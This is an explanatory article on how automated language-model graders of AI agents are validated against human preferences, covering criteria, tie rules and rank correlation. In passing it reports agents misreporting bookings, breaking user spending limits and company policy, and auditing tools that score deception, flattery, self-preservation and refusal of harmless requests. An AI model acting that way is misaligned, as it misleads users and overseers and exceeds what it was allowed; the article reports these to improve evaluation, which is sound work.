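# Preference agreement as a test of automated graders of AI agents

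## What does it mean for an automated grader to share human preferences?

Preference agreement tests the programs that grade AI agents. An agent here is software built around a language model that carries out a request in several steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a booking system and using the results to choose its next step. An automated grader, usually a second language model with written instructions, reads the record of that work and scores it. Given two such records, the test checks whether people prefer the one the grader scored higher.

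Researchers call the record of one attempt at a task a trajectory, or a run. It contains the agent's messages and actions, the tools' outputs and the final result. The agent's messages may not match what it actually did. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by telling the customer the flight is booked. The database may contain no reservation, so a grader may need to check both the message and the database.

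Suppose a user asks a booking agent for a return flight from Leeds to Lisbon on fixed dates, for no more than £200, and wants to see the price before paying. In run A, the agent searches eleven times, repeating itself more than once, finds a fare of £185, shows it to the user and books it when the user says yes. In run B, the agent finds a fare of £230 on its second search and books it straight away. Both runs end with a valid reservation on the right route and dates, so a check for the reservation alone passes both.

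### What a pass or a fail leaves out

Many benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare agents, work much like that check. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined three models' successful runs on τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. A language model checked each run for six kinds of violation, including breaking company policy, misreporting data and ignoring what the user had asked for. Depending on the model, between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. When those runs no longer counted as successes, the models' ranking changed. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 fell from 68% to 16%, behind Kimi-K2-Thinking, which fell from 61% to 27%. These counts rely on an automated grader, but the researchers read all 131 suspect airline runs and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them.

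*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a starker figure from a later version of the same benchmark, where 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score contained a procedural violation. Many of these violations were probably minor. Across all runs by the same model, most violations were writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the rules forbade but few customers would mind. Booking a £230 flight against a £200 limit is more serious, but a count of violations treats the two alike.

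A failing grade can also hide differences between runs. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, describe three failed runs of one data-analysis task. Judged from their logs, the runs met three, five and all nine of the task's requirements, but the benchmark's own check rejected the file saved in the last run. Sometimes the grade itself is wrong. Anthropic's guide describes a flight-booking test that its model Opus 4.5 failed by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, which got the user a better deal than the test's designers had foreseen.

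*Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) tested how well different measures tell better runs from worse. It used deliberately worsened versions of an ideal agent, so the correct order was known in advance. Success rate recovered only 12.8% of the correct preferences, because it cannot separate agents that all reach the goal and differ only in how they get there. A measure that also accounted for path length recovered 91.8%.

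The usual remedy is to score a run on several criteria, each a stated requirement or quality. For the booking agent, these might be task completion, respect for the user's limits, and efficiency. Ordinary code can check some of these, since comparing £230 with £200 takes no judgement, but it works badly for solutions nobody anticipated. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents for success, side effects and pointless repetition. The benchmarks' own rules passed only 56% of the runs that the experts considered successful.

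Experts are slow and expensive, which leaves language models. They are cheap and flexible, and they can judge things like tone or needless effort that are hard to write a rule for. But when Lù and colleagues tested twelve language-model graders, about three in ten of the runs that even the most precise one marked as successes were failures, according to experts. Those graders used models that are now well out of date. Newer ones may well do better, but this has to be checked, and the rest of the subject is about how to check it.

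### Different scores, same preference

Suppose a person and an automated grader each score the two booking runs from 0 to 10 on each of the three criteria, and the overall score is the plain average of those three scores.

| | Person, run A | Person, run B | Grader, run A | Grader, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Respect for the user's limits | 9 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Efficiency | 6 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
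| Overall score | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The grader scores five of the six criteria more harshly than the person does and the sixth more leniently, but both put run A ahead.

Subtracting run B's overall score from run A's gives a gap of +2 for the person and +1 for the grader. Both gaps are positive, so both favour A. A negative gap would favour B, and a gap of zero would be a tie. The sign of the grader's gap gives its implied preference. The preference is "implied" because the grader scored the runs separately and was never asked which was better. "Preference" here means only that one run's score was higher, not that the grader wants anything.

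The person's choice is the reference preference, which counts as correct for the pair. In this example it also comes from scores, but a researcher could instead show someone both runs and ask which is better. The grader shares the human preference on that pair when its implied preference points the same way as the reference preference. This is a modest requirement, because the grader could score the runs half as far apart as the person does, or be three points too strict on efficiency, and still agree.

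The table also compares the person and the grader on each criterion. Both favour A on respect for limits and B on efficiency. On task completion, the person puts A slightly ahead, but the grader gives both runs a 7. So a grader can agree with a person about the runs overall and still fail to distinguish them on one criterion.

### Scoring runs alone or side by side

The grader in the example is pointwise, meaning that it sees one run and gives it a score. A pairwise grader sees both runs together and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the instructions allow it. Both methods yield preferences. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), for instance, uses a pairwise grader's answer directly and compares the two scores from a pointwise grader. The same model often gives different preferences under the two methods.

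Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had graders judge answers to chat prompts in two ways, by comparing two answers directly and by scoring each one separately. They rewrote the answer that a grader had liked less to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, which should not make it better. In direct comparisons, the graders switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases. With separate scores, the preference switched in only 9%. In another experiment, both answers followed every instruction, so the right verdict was a tie. Separate scoring gave ties in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the model, and direct comparison in only 2% to 7%.

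*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Two graders scored each answer in a pair separately, and the two answers' scores differed by less than 0.4 points on average on a ten-point scale. When the graders had to pick a winner, their choice changed between repetitions on many of the questions where the scores hardly differed.

This seems to favor pointwise grading, but a grader that gives nearly everything the same score is also hard to sway, and it is useless for telling runs apart. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found this problem in grading descriptions of a simulated spacecraft landing, where the true value of each continuation was known. Both graders tested were more accurate when they compared descriptions than when they scored them separately. The stronger grader's scores bunched at the extremes, with 731 of 2,046 descriptions getting a 9 and 274 getting a 0,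 so half of the pairs were tied. Separate scoring therefore seems able to hide real differences, just as direct comparison can create false ones, and the size of each effect will depend on the grader and the material.

There is a more practical reason to test graders pointwise when they will be used that way. A booking agent in service produces one run per customer, so the grader has to score that run without a second one for comparison. Showing the same model two runs at once would test a different procedure, and the agent's developers would learn little from a good result about the scores on their dashboard. Deriving the preference from separate scores tests the grader as it is used, while the people who supply the reference can still compare runs.

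### What validating a grader means

Validating a grader means checking its output against independently trusted judgements, usually human ones, on runs like those it will grade. The validation covers the whole combination of model, instructions and criteria, for a particular kind of task. Lù and colleagues found that no single model was the best grader on all five of their benchmarks, so a grader that does well on shopping sites still needs to be checked on office software.

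The measures used to check a grader against human judgments fall into three families. Preference agreement is the share of pairs of runs in which the grader prefers the same run that people prefer. The booking example counts as one pair in which they agree.

Correlation measures whether the grader's scores tend to rise and fall with the human scores across a whole collection of runs. Some versions use the score values, and others use only the rank order. The booking example is too small for this measure because, with two runs and no ties, the correlation can only be perfectly positive or perfectly negative.

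Agreement on scores or labels, the most literal of the three, means that the grader gives the same number or the same verdict as a person. In the example, the grader never gives the same number. If the pass mark is 7 overall, the person passes run A and fails run B, while the grader fails both, so they agree only on B. This grader would satisfy a developer who wanted to know which run was better, but a developer who used it to decide whether a run was good enough would have rejected run A, which the person thought was fine.

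Exact agreement and rank correlation also diverge for real graders. *Mobile-R1* (2025), a project that trains agents to operate phones, had three people re-score 30 runs that a language model had already placed on a five-level scale. The grader matched the majority of the people on 21 runs and was one level off on the other nine. Exact agreement was therefore only 70%, but the rank correlation was 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. The sample covered all five levels, which makes a high correlation easier to get. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, raises the reverse concern that a grader that is too strict by a constant amount can correlate highly with human marks while differing greatly from them. A high correlation also does not guarantee agreement on who passes.

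One reason not to require a grader to match human scores is that people's scores don't match each other. For *GroupTravelBench* (2026), which tests agents that plan trips for groups, three people scored 100 runs from 1 to 5 on five criteria. On average, their scores were 0.62 points from the median of the three. If people differ that much on the same run, the gap between a grader's score and any one person's score is partly due to that person. Asking which of two runs is better avoids having to settle what a 4 means, although people can also disagree about which run is better.

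The idea of comparing implied preferences is older than agents. In information retrieval, Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010), in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, showed pairs of search results to 296 people and found that they tended to prefer the system with the better score. In machine translation, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, measured how often each automatic metric picked the same system as human judges. The idea has also been used in reward design, which means writing the formula that gives a learning agent its points. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculated what nine published formulas would award to a car that crashes halfway to its destination and to a car that stays parked, and seven of them gave more to the car that crashes. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving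 Reward Design in RL*, later turned this kind of comparison into a graded measure. By 2026 researchers were applying the idea to graders of agents. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, build the test pairs automatically. *BlenderWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that create 3D scenes and objects, relied on people instead. Three reviewers judged each of 150 pairs and reached a majority verdict on 147. The best grader's scores matched that verdict in 83% of cases, and less often when the two scores were close.

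## How does a grader turn an agent's run into criterion scores?

Grading a run by criteria takes four steps. A person or a model writes the criteria, the grader receives the trajectory, it gives a verdict with evidence on each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into an overall score. Developers can make different choices at every step, so their scores can imply opposite preferences between the same two runs.

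Qin and colleagues describe a complete procedure of this kind, called Grounded Checklist Partial Credit (GCPC). They developed it on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks for agents that use tools. Each task has a verifier, a program that tests the finished work and passes or fails it. GCPC adds a checklist of yes/no items to show how much of the task a run completed.

### Writing the criteria

The researchers wrote general rules for a good checklist item, and a language model used them to write a checklist for each task. The model was given the task's instructions and the verifier's tests, but no runs or sample solution. It had to support each item with a word-for-word quotation from the instructions, and a script rejected any item whose quotation did not appear in them. Each checklist has 4 to 15 items.

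The researchers froze each checklist before the grader saw any run. Otherwise a model could write items that favor what one run happened to do well, making the comparison with a second run unfair.

A quotation shows that an item belongs to the task, but not that the list is complete. If the booking agent's checklist has no item about showing the price before paying, a run that skips this step loses no points, and no formula applied later can correct for the missing item.

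The wording of a criterion matters too. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents software for grading with rubrics, borrows two rules from educational testing. A criterion should cover only one quality, because a low score for "accurate and well written" doesn't show which quality was lacking. It should also name something observable, such as the number of sources in a report, because graders may well disagree about whether the research is excellent.

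Some graders use the same criteria for every task, such as "respect for the user's limits", rather than criteria written for one request, such as "the fare is no more than £200". Generic criteria save work, but the grader then has to figure out what the user's limits were. Qin and colleagues compared the two approaches by measuring how often a run that passed the verifier scored higher than one that failed. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Task-specific checklists reached 0.689 and a list of five fixed questions reached 0.613. A grader that gave the whole run a single score from 0 to 10 reached 0.619.

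The gain seems to come from fitting the criteria to the task, since splitting the judgement into several fixed questions did not help by itself. The evidence is fairly weak, because the task-specific and generic lists covered partly different sets of runs, and on runs that both methods scored, the confidence interval for GCPC's lead over the single score just included zero.

### Reading the run and giving verdicts

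In GCPC, a second language model receives the checklist and the log of one run. It labels each item yes or no, or abstains if the log does not contain enough evidence to decide. Only tool outputs and file contents count as evidence. For example, the model would accept a confirmation number returned by the booking system as evidence that a flight was booked, but not the agent's message saying so.

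To test whether the grader's verdicts depended on the evidence, the researchers took 218 items it had marked yes and replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible but wrong value. The grader changed its verdict to no on 73.5% of the items, abstained on 4.6%, and kept its yes verdict on the remaining 21.9%.

GCPC's grader gets the whole checklist at once. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) instead calls the grader separately for each item. The benchmark has 200 long web tasks, such as using several websites to plan a trip, with about six rubric items each. In each call, the grader receives the task for context, one item with a note on how to check it, the full list of the agent's actions and every screenshot in order. It writes out its reasoning, citing particular steps, and answers success or failure. Under its instructions, the grader must answer failure if the agent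 could not meet the requirement because a site blocked it.

The researchers compared these verdicts with human labels on 120 runs by one agent. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. Kappa was 0.788 for the individual items and 0.508 for a holistic grader, taken from an earlier benchmark, that gave each run a single pass or fail.

Those two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts items and the other counts whole runs. But when the researchers passed a run only if it met every item, kappa for the rubric-based verdicts rose to 0.849, so the advantage also holds for whole runs. It is less clear how large the advantage would be elsewhere, because the human annotators had also judged the runs item by item with the same rubric, which probably favoured the rubric-based grader.

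The study also can't show that separate calls are better than one call, since the holistic grader had no rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch make separate calls the default in their software because a grader that judges everything together may let one strong impression affect its other scores. If run B's overspending also lowers its efficiency score, the developer in effect counts the same fault twice. The worry is sensible, but they did not compare the two arrangements. Separate calls are more expensive, since grading a run on six items means sending the same record, possibly with a hundred screenshots, six times.

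The choice of model may matter more than any of this. When Qin and colleagues ran the same checklists three times with the same model, the scores were very consistent. When they switched to a different model, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.615. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on 80 chatbot conversations, three models matched the reference labels on 60%, 51% and 19% of the decisions, while changes to the grading set-up changed any one model's agreement by about five percentage points at most. They ran each set-up only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

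### Combining the verdicts

The usual formula is a weighted average:

overall score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is the score on a criterion, with a yes counted as 1 and a no as 0, and w is the criterion's weight. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to grade agents that act as personal assistants on a simulated desktop. Its weights add up to one for each task.

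GCPC weights all items equally and leaves out abstentions, so its score is the number of yes labels divided by the number of items decided. The three failed data-analysis runs mentioned earlier satisfied three, five and nine of their nine items, so they score 0.333, 0.556 and 1.000 from the logs alone. The third run's perfect score is awkward because the verifier marked that run as failed.

GCPC therefore has a second version of the score that includes the official outcome. After the grader finishes, a script adds one more item to the list, marked yes if the verifier passed the run and no if it failed. The third run's 9/9 becomes 9/10, and the three scores become 0.300, 0.500 and 0.900. The order stays the same, but a failed run can no longer reach 1.

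When a run passes, the script also sets every item that the verifier tests directly to yes, regardless of the grader's answer, because those tests succeeded. It changes nothing when a run fails, since the overall failure doesn't show which requirements the agent missed.

A much stricter rule gives a run 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, all three of these runs score 0 once the official outcome is on the list. The two rules can give the same agent very different scores. In *MyPCBench*, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B earned 42.5% of the available credit on average but met all the criteria on only 7.6% of the tasks. The strict rule also discards a lot of information about how runs compare, because any two runs that each miss a criterion tie at 0, even if one missed a detail and the other did almost nothing.

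The weighted average has the opposite fault, because it lets many small successes make up for a serious failure. Suppose the booking agent's checklist has ten equally weighted items. One run breaks the £200 limit but satisfies the other nine items, so it scores 0.9. Another stays within the limit but fails two presentation items, so it scores 0.8. These scores imply a preference for the run that overspent.

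A gate prevents this by capping the overall score when a run fails a particular criterion. If breaking the limit caps the score at 0.5, the first run drops from 0.9 to 0.5 and the preference reverses. The all-criteria-met rule is the extreme case, in which every criterion is a gate and the cap is zero. GCPC's extra item works as a very mild gate, capping a failed run at 0.9 if it has nine other decided items and at 0.75 if it has three.

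With a gate, two runs that break the limit may tie at exactly 0.5, even if one was otherwise much better. A gate also increases the effect of the grader's mistakes on that criterion, so it suits requirements that ordinary code can check, such as a price.

Autorubric offers negative weights as a softer option. These subtract a penalty when the grader finds a specified fault, and a large enough penalty has much the same effect as a gate. But Autorubric's scores cannot fall below zero, so several bad runs can tie at zero.

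### Ties and close pairs

Yes/no items are easy to state and check, but they lose differences of degree. In the earlier example, the grader gave run A 7, 8 and 3 for completion, limits and efficiency, and run B 7, 3 and 5, which put A ahead. If scores of at least 5 become a yes and lower scores a no, run A gets yes, yes, no and run B gets yes, no, yes. Each run then meets two of the three criteria, so the preference for A becomes a tie.

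With equal weights, a list of n yes/no items allows only n + 1 different scores, so short lists produce many ties. Qin and colleagues applied GCPC to two coding benchmarks, using pairs of runs in which one passed and the other failed the same task. On Terminal-Bench, where the checklists averaged nearly seven items, log-only scoring produced ties in 27 of 69 pairs, while the passing run scored higher in 40 and the failing run in two. On SWE-bench Verified, where the checklists averaged about three items, 58 of 74 pairs were tied.

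List length was only one cause. The grader also abstained on 42% of the SWE-bench items because many logs did not contain enough evidence. In one pair, both runs satisfied all three items on the list, and only the official tests could distinguish them.

Scales with more levels produce fewer ties, but a grader is less likely to choose the right level. In a separate test on 100 chatbot conversations, the best of Rao and Callison-Burch's three models matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Because only one criterion was yes/no, the subject matter may explain the difference as much as the scale does. An error of one level can easily reverse the order of two runs with close scores, but it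 hardly matters when the scores are far apart.

When two runs are close, which one scores higher also depends on the weights. The score gap between two runs is the weighted average of their gaps on each criterion. In the booking example, both runs scored 7 for completion, so its weight doesn't affect which run comes out ahead. Run A scored 5 points higher on respect for limits and 2 points lower on efficiency. It wins if efficiency weighs less than two and a half times as much as respect for limits, and run B wins if efficiency weighs more than that.

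Few developers would choose such weights for a booking agent. But speed might well deserve that much weight for an agent that looks up facts, and the same criterion scores would then favour the other run. If a run wins on every criterion, it wins under any set of positive weights. So weights need the most care when different criteria favour different runs.

### When the evidence is missing

When a grader abstains on an item, there are several ways to score it. GCPC drops the item. Other graders count it as a failure, and Autorubric lets the user choose between these options or give partial credit. Suppose two runs of a nine-item task both fail the official check. Run X's log is so sparse that the grader can decide only two items, and it marks both satisfied. Run Y's log is complete and shows seven items satisfied and two missed.

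| Treatment of abstentions | Run X | Run Y | Preferred run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 2/2 = 1.00 | 7/9 = 0.78 | X |
| Counted as failures | 2/9 = 0.22 | 7/9 = 0.78 | Y |
| Given half credit | 5.5/9 = 0.61 | 7/9 = 0.78 | Y |
| Dropped, with the official failure added | 2/3 = 0.67 | 7/10 = 0.70 | Y |

The verdicts are identical in every row, but run X wins only under the first rule. GCPC's extra item can also change the order of two failed runs, as in the last row, because it counts for more in a run with few decided items.

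Qin and colleagues tried counting abstentions as failures on 3,811 runs. This increased the difference between the average scores of passing and failing runs from 0.338 to 0.445, but they kept the original rule because the increase came from treating a lack of evidence as proof of failure. Their script had probably also biased the comparison, because it had already turned many items in the passing runs into yes labels, so the failing runs had more abstentions left to lose points on.

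Each rule is wrong in some cases. If the logging software doesn't record file contents, counting the gaps as failures penalizes the agent for something it didn't cause. But if the agent was supposed to show its work and didn't, dropping those items rewards it for showing less. A developer can at least see the problem by reporting the share of items the grader could decide, as GCPC does. For run X this share is 22%, which is a good reason to distrust its perfect score.

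### Criteria for conduct

The criteria so far mostly concern whether the agent did the job, while those in Anthropic's open-source tool *Petri* (2025) mostly concern how a model behaves. One language model, the auditor, plays out a scenario with the model under test, for example by giving it company files that contain signs of fraud. Another model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 default criteria, called dimensions.

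The tool's earlier documentation, Safety Research's *Scorer*, lists behaviours such as deceiving the user, flattery, acting out of self-preservation, helping with misuse and refusing harmless requests. An agent can complete its task perfectly and still score badly on these. In run B, the agent booked a £230 flight without asking, and a grader might penalise that as unexpected initiative even though the reservation was valid.

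Petri's grader collects quotations from the transcript before it writes its summary and explains its scores. Anthropic found that the grader invented fewer details this way. The developers also noticed that it sometimes gave a high score for misaligned behaviour, against the written definition, because it had found something else worth flagging. They added vaguer criteria, such as "disappointing", so that the grader could record those concerns separately. This sometimes seemed to help, though they describe the benefit as anecdotal. The apparent benefit suggests that when a grader scores all the criteria in one pass, its score on one can depend on which others are on the list.

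Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. In Meridian Labs' current guide, *Running Audits*, the grader still scores dozens of dimensions in a single pass. The guide recommends the strongest model available as the grader, because weaker ones give noisier scores that can hide differences between the models under test.

Even a strong grader is not fully consistent. When the same model scored each transcript twice in Anthropic's early experiments, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so a narrow preference could easily change on a second scoring. For the results in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), three different models scored every transcript.

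On most dimensions a high score is bad, so the preferred run is the one with the lower score, but on a few, such as "admirable", a higher score is better. If a developer averages the raw scores without first reversing those few, the result will be meaningless.

Some dimensions also measure the test itself, such as whether the auditor failed to set up a sensible scenario. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises checking these first and discarding or repeating any run where the audit went wrong. This resembles a gate, but it removes the run from the comparison instead of lowering its score, as an ordinary gate would. The same guide recommends paying more attention to differences between sets of runs than to the scores themselves, because the grader is better at applying one rubric consistently than at giving the correct score.

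## How is preference agreement calculated, and how should ties count?

A pair of runs counts as 1 if the grader's implied preference, the sign of its score gap, matches the reference preference, and as 0 if it doesn't. Preference agreement is the average over all N pairs:

preference agreement = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N

Here m is the 1 or 0 for each pair. In the booking example, m = 1 because the grader and the person both favoured run A. Chang and colleagues build their pairs so that one run should be better, and they always subtract the worse run's score from the better run's. Agreement is then the share of pairs with a positive difference.

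Preference agreement uses only the sign of the gap between two scores, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 5. A grader that picks at random will agree about half the time, so the baseline is 0.5, not 0.

The formula doesn't specify which pairs to include or what to do when the gap is zero. Both choices can greatly change the result.

### Which pairs to include

Suppose a person scores two runs of an easy task 9 and 8, and two runs of a hard task 3 and 2. A grader gives the easy runs 8 and 9 and the hard runs 2 and 3. It gets the order wrong on both tasks, so its agreement within tasks is 0 out of 2. The other four pairs each compare an easy run with a hard one, and the grader gets all of those right. Over all six pairs its agreement is 4/6, or 67%, although it can't tell a better attempt from a worse one at the same task.

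Pairs across tasks soon outnumber the rest. Ten tasks with four runs each give 60 pairs within tasks and 720 across them.

The same thing happens with real graders. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts. The correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 when all the answers were pooled, but 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. About three quarters of the variation in the grader's scores was between prompts. Much of the apparent agreement therefore came from the grader giving higher scores on prompts that tended to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

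*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), a study of how to test translation metrics (programs that score translations), uses a check that would expose this. Alongside the real metrics, it includes "sentinel" metrics, which are given only part of the material, such as the source text without the translation, and so should rank low. The equivalent for agents would be a grader given the task but not the run. It would have no basis for ranking runs of the same task, but it could do quite well at comparing runs of different tasks by predicting which tasks are hard.

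Whether to compare pairs only within tasks or also across them depends on how the grader will be used. A developer choosing between two versions of a booking agent on the same requests needs pairs within tasks. A developer looking for the worst of last week's conversations needs scores that are also comparable across tasks. Reference preferences are harder to get for pairs across tasks, because it is odd to ask whether a decent flight booking is better than an excellent refund.

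Agreement can be averaged over pairs or over tasks. A task with n runs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so six runs give 15 pairs and two runs give one. Suppose a grader gets 12 of 15 pairs right on one task and two of five right across five other tasks with one pair each. Its agreement is 14/20, or 0.70, averaged over pairs, but 0.47 averaged over tasks, because each task then counts equally. The first figure mostly reflects the task with six runs, which supplies 15 of the 20 pairs. Taking the same number of pairs from each task avoids this imbalance.

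Pairs from the same task aren't independent, because they share runs and a request. Landesberg therefore calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts instead of single pairs.

### Four ways to count a tie

Grader ties are common when scores are coarse, and people tie pairs too if the instructions let them. Suppose a test has ten pairs:

- On five, the grader and the people prefer the same run.
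- On one, they prefer opposite runs.
- On two, the grader ties but the people have a preference.
- On one, the people tie but the grader has a preference.
- On one, both tie.

| Rule | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A grader tie is an error | 5/8 | 0.625 |
| A grader tie earns half credit | (5 + 1)/8 | 0.75 |
| Grader ties are dropped | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| A tie is a third possible answer | (5 + 1)/10 | 0.60 |

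The first three rules leave out the two pairs that the people tied, because those pairs have no preferred run for the grader to match. The fourth rule keeps them and gives the grader credit for the pair that it and the people both tied.

Chang and colleagues count ties as errors because, they argue, a deployed grader that can't separate two runs gives its user nothing to act on. Their reference never contains a tie. They tested 25 models as graders on 1,000 pairs, and the tie rates ranged from 3.4% to 56.9%, so the rule matters a lot. The first two columns of figures in the table below are theirs, rounded, and the last two are calculated from them.

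| Grader | Tie rate | Ties as errors | Half credit | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4% | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 79% | 81% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27% | 68% | 82% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 57% | 37% | 65% | 85% |

Gemma's agreement is 17 points lower than Claude Opus 5's when ties count as errors and five points higher when ties are dropped. Gemma gives equal scores on more than a quarter of the pairs, but when its two scores differ, they nearly always differ in the right direction.

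Counting ties as errors also limits the accuracy a grader can score. Qwen3 4B tied on 57% of its pairs, so it could not have scored above 43% even if all its other judgements were correct. Chang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.946 between tie rate and accuracy, and conclude that coarse scoring is often the problem. That is probably true, but part of the correlation arises because the rule counts every tie as an error.

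The rule is also easy to exploit. If Qwen3's developers added a tiny random number to every score, about half of its ties would become correct answers and its agreement would rise from 37% to roughly 65%, though the scores would be no more informative. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reports this weakness in the tests of translation metrics. Breaking ties at random raised one metric's score from −0.459 to about 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1.

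Half credit removes that incentive, because a coin flip would earn the same on average. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Visual Gym*, use this rule to check a grader of AI assistants that guide people through tasks. Forty-five participants cooked in a simulator with three unnamed assistants and ranked them after each of three rounds. For each participant and each pair of assistants, the researchers checked whether the assistant the participant ranked higher more often also had the higher average score. Equal scores earned half credit, and comparisons without a human preference were left out. Agreement was 78.5%.

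That figure is for averages over several sessions. Averaging removes some of the noise in individual scores, so the same grader might well do worse when comparing two single runs. Averages also rarely tie exactly, so the half-credit rule probably made little difference here.

Half credit has a flaw too, because it gives a grader that ties every pair the same 0.5 that a guessing grader gets on average. A developer who sees ties knows to look elsewhere for an answer, but could mistake guesses for real preferences.

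Dropping ties measures only how often the grader is right on the pairs it doesn't tie, which can be badly misleading on its own. Landesberg's grader could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it tied 66.5% of the pairs. Its agreement was 67.6% with ties dropped and 55.2% with half credit. The half-credit figure is the better guide to how the grader performed in use, because when Landesberg used the scores to pick the best of four answers, breaking ties at random, the pick was right 31.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

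Many of those ties were between answers the model could tell apart. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, Landesberg had the same model compare the two answers directly, and ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. With ties dropped, agreement was 81.1% for direct comparison and 75.2% for separate scores. With half credit for ties, the figures were 80.6% and 60.5%, so dropping ties had hidden most of the difference between the two methods.

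### When people see no difference

All three rules ignore pairs that people tied, which can favour the wrong grader. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six translations that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives the same scores but swaps the last two. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it ranks the four translations that people scored equally. If the pairs that people tied are left out, nine pairs remain, and the second metric gets all nine right while the first gets eight. If those pairs are included and a tie is allowed as an answer, the first metric gets 14 of the 15 pairs right and the second gets nine.

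*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) makes the same distinction for graders that compare two answers directly. A tie is correct if the answers differ only in how they present citations, but the grader has missed a real difference if it declares a tie when one answer has a moderately better supporting argument. The tie rate alone can't distinguish correct ties from missed differences.

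Leaving out human ties also makes a test easier, because ties are more common in close comparisons. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which studies people's preferences between models, finds a median tie rate of 21.1% among closely matched models. It concludes that discarding ties gives a best-case estimate of how easily people's votes can separate two models. The same caution applies to graders, since the discarded pairs are those where a grader is most likely to report a preference that people don't have.

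In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept ties in the human judgments. They had trained an agent to talk with people who have dementia, and used a language model to score the care it gave. To check those scores, they took 400 pairs, each comparing the trained agent with another model in the same situation. Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. The majority verdict was the reference, and if all three disagreed, the pair counted as a tie. For the grader, a pair was a tie unless its two scores differed by more than 0.05.

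Agreement over the three possible answers was 81.3%, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.64. Of the 75 mismatches, only 24 were pairs where the grader reversed the human preference. In the other 51, people called a tie and the grader picked a winner.

Those 51 are weaker evidence about the grader than they seem, because the researchers set the threshold at the median gap among the pairs that people had tied, which put about half of those pairs outside it. Surprisingly, the counts also leave no pairs on which people had a preference and the grader tied. The grader must have agreed with people on considerably more than 81.3% of the pairs where they had a preference.

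Counting ties as a third answer lets a useless grader score well if people tie often. In the English–German data that Deutsch and colleagues used, people gave equal scores to 53% of the pairs. A hypothetical metric that tied every pair would reach 53.4% agreement, while the best real metric reached 60.5%. An agreement figure calculated this way means little without the share of human ties.

### Preference agreement as a rank correlation

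Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation from 1938, also compares pairs. It counts the pairs that two sets of scores put in the same order (C) and those they put in opposite orders (D). Without ties, tau is (C − D)/(C + D), which runs from −1 when the two orders are completely reversed to 1 when they are identical.

This is preference agreement on a different scale. Leave out the pairs that people tied, and let T be the number that only the grader tied. With half credit, agreement is

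A = (C + T/2) / (C + D + T)

Doubling A and subtracting 1 gives

2A − 1 = (2C + T − C − D − T) / (C + D + T) = (C − D) / (C + D + T)

The last expression is Kendall's tau, with the grader's ties counted in the total but not as agreements or disagreements. In the ten-pair example, A is 0.75 and tau is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. Zheng and colleagues report their result both ways, as 78.5% agreement and as a tau of about 0.57.

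Each of the other tie rules has its own version of tau, and the conversion is always 2A − 1. In the example, tau is 0.25 if ties count as errors, 0.67 if they are dropped, and 0.20 if a tie is treated as a third answer. According to Deutsch and colleagues, an annual competition for translation metrics counted metric ties as errors from 2010 to 2012, dropped them in 2013, in effect gave them half credit from 2014 to 2016, and then counted them as errors again.

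In 2021 the competition moved to tau-b, the version in many statistics packages. Tau-b adjusts the denominator so that the result can still reach 1 when both sets of scores contain ties in the same places. If H is the number of pairs that only the people tied, then

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + H)(C + D + T))

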